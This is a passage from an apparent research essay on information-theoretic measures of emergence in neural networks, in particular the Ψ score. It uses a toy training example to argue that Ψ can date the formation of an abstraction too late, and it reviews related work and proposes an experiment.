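All these measures describe the network's own activity, so a change in the score need not coincide with a change in what the network has learned about its environment. Suppose a network with two units learns to track the blocks of the original four-state chain in the following stages.

| Stage | How the network stores the block | Information about the next block (bits) | Ψ |
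|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | It doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of training | One unit shows the block | 0.53 | 0 |
| End of training | The units match in A and differ in B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The network acquires its macro-level representation between the first and second stages, but Ψ does not rise until between the second and third, when the network changes only how it encodes that representation. A researcher who used Ψ to detect when an abstraction forms would therefore date it too late.

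The choice of target is part of the problem. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that most claims of emergence in AI are too informal to compare or dispute. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. Ψ usually measures information about the macro variable's own future instead. *Invariance before structure* suggests that researchers could replace that future with another quantity suited to the task, such as the environment's next state.

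This would prevent a steady rhythm unrelated to the environment from scoring highly, but it would not change any figure in the table, because the stored and real blocks are the same there. Riedl and Rosas' criterion would also exclude the mid-training network, which has a good model of the blocks but no synergy. Synergy concerns how a network divides information among its units, rather than the macro-level question of which information it keeps.

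Some researchers avoid the problem by looking for macro variables in the data. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains networks to compress a system's state into fewer variables, predict the next values of those variables, and convert them back into a detailed prediction. The training maximises the effective information of the compressed dynamics while keeping the detailed prediction accurate. Yang and colleagues applied the method to simulated flocks of birds, Conway's Game of Life and brain scans. Yuan and colleagues compare this kind of search to causal representation learning, in which a network tries to find the causal variables behind its data.

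In this case, the macro-level does belong to the environment. But the researchers built the preference for it into the training objective, so their success shows that a network can find such a level when rewarded for it, not that ordinary training leads there. The requirement for accurate detail also excludes some closed levels, such as the number of gas molecules in each chamber, which could not be converted back into a good prediction of where each molecule will be.

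Among the studies of ordinary training, *Invariance before structure* comes closest to connecting a network's activity with a model of its environment. Besides Ψ, it tracks the mutual information between the learned representation and the true state of the system, which increased during training. Rajpal and Goodman can therefore check that a representation whose Ψ is rising also carries information about the environment. They cannot show that the representation is macro-level, because the state they compare it with is the system's full description. They also did not intervene on the environment or the bottleneck, so the mutual information does not show that the network has a causal model or that it uses the variables in the way their equations require.

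Changing the environment would turn this design into a version of the test with the slow bit and the fast bit. The experimenters could replace the noise in some of the unused input dimensions with a second system that is influenced by the first but does not influence it. They would keep the rotation fixed, make the bottleneck too narrow to hold both systems, and adjust the systems to be equally useful for prediction. They could then measure Ψ in the same networks to find out whether it rises when a preference for the first system (the closed level) appears, or only when the code becomes more distributed.
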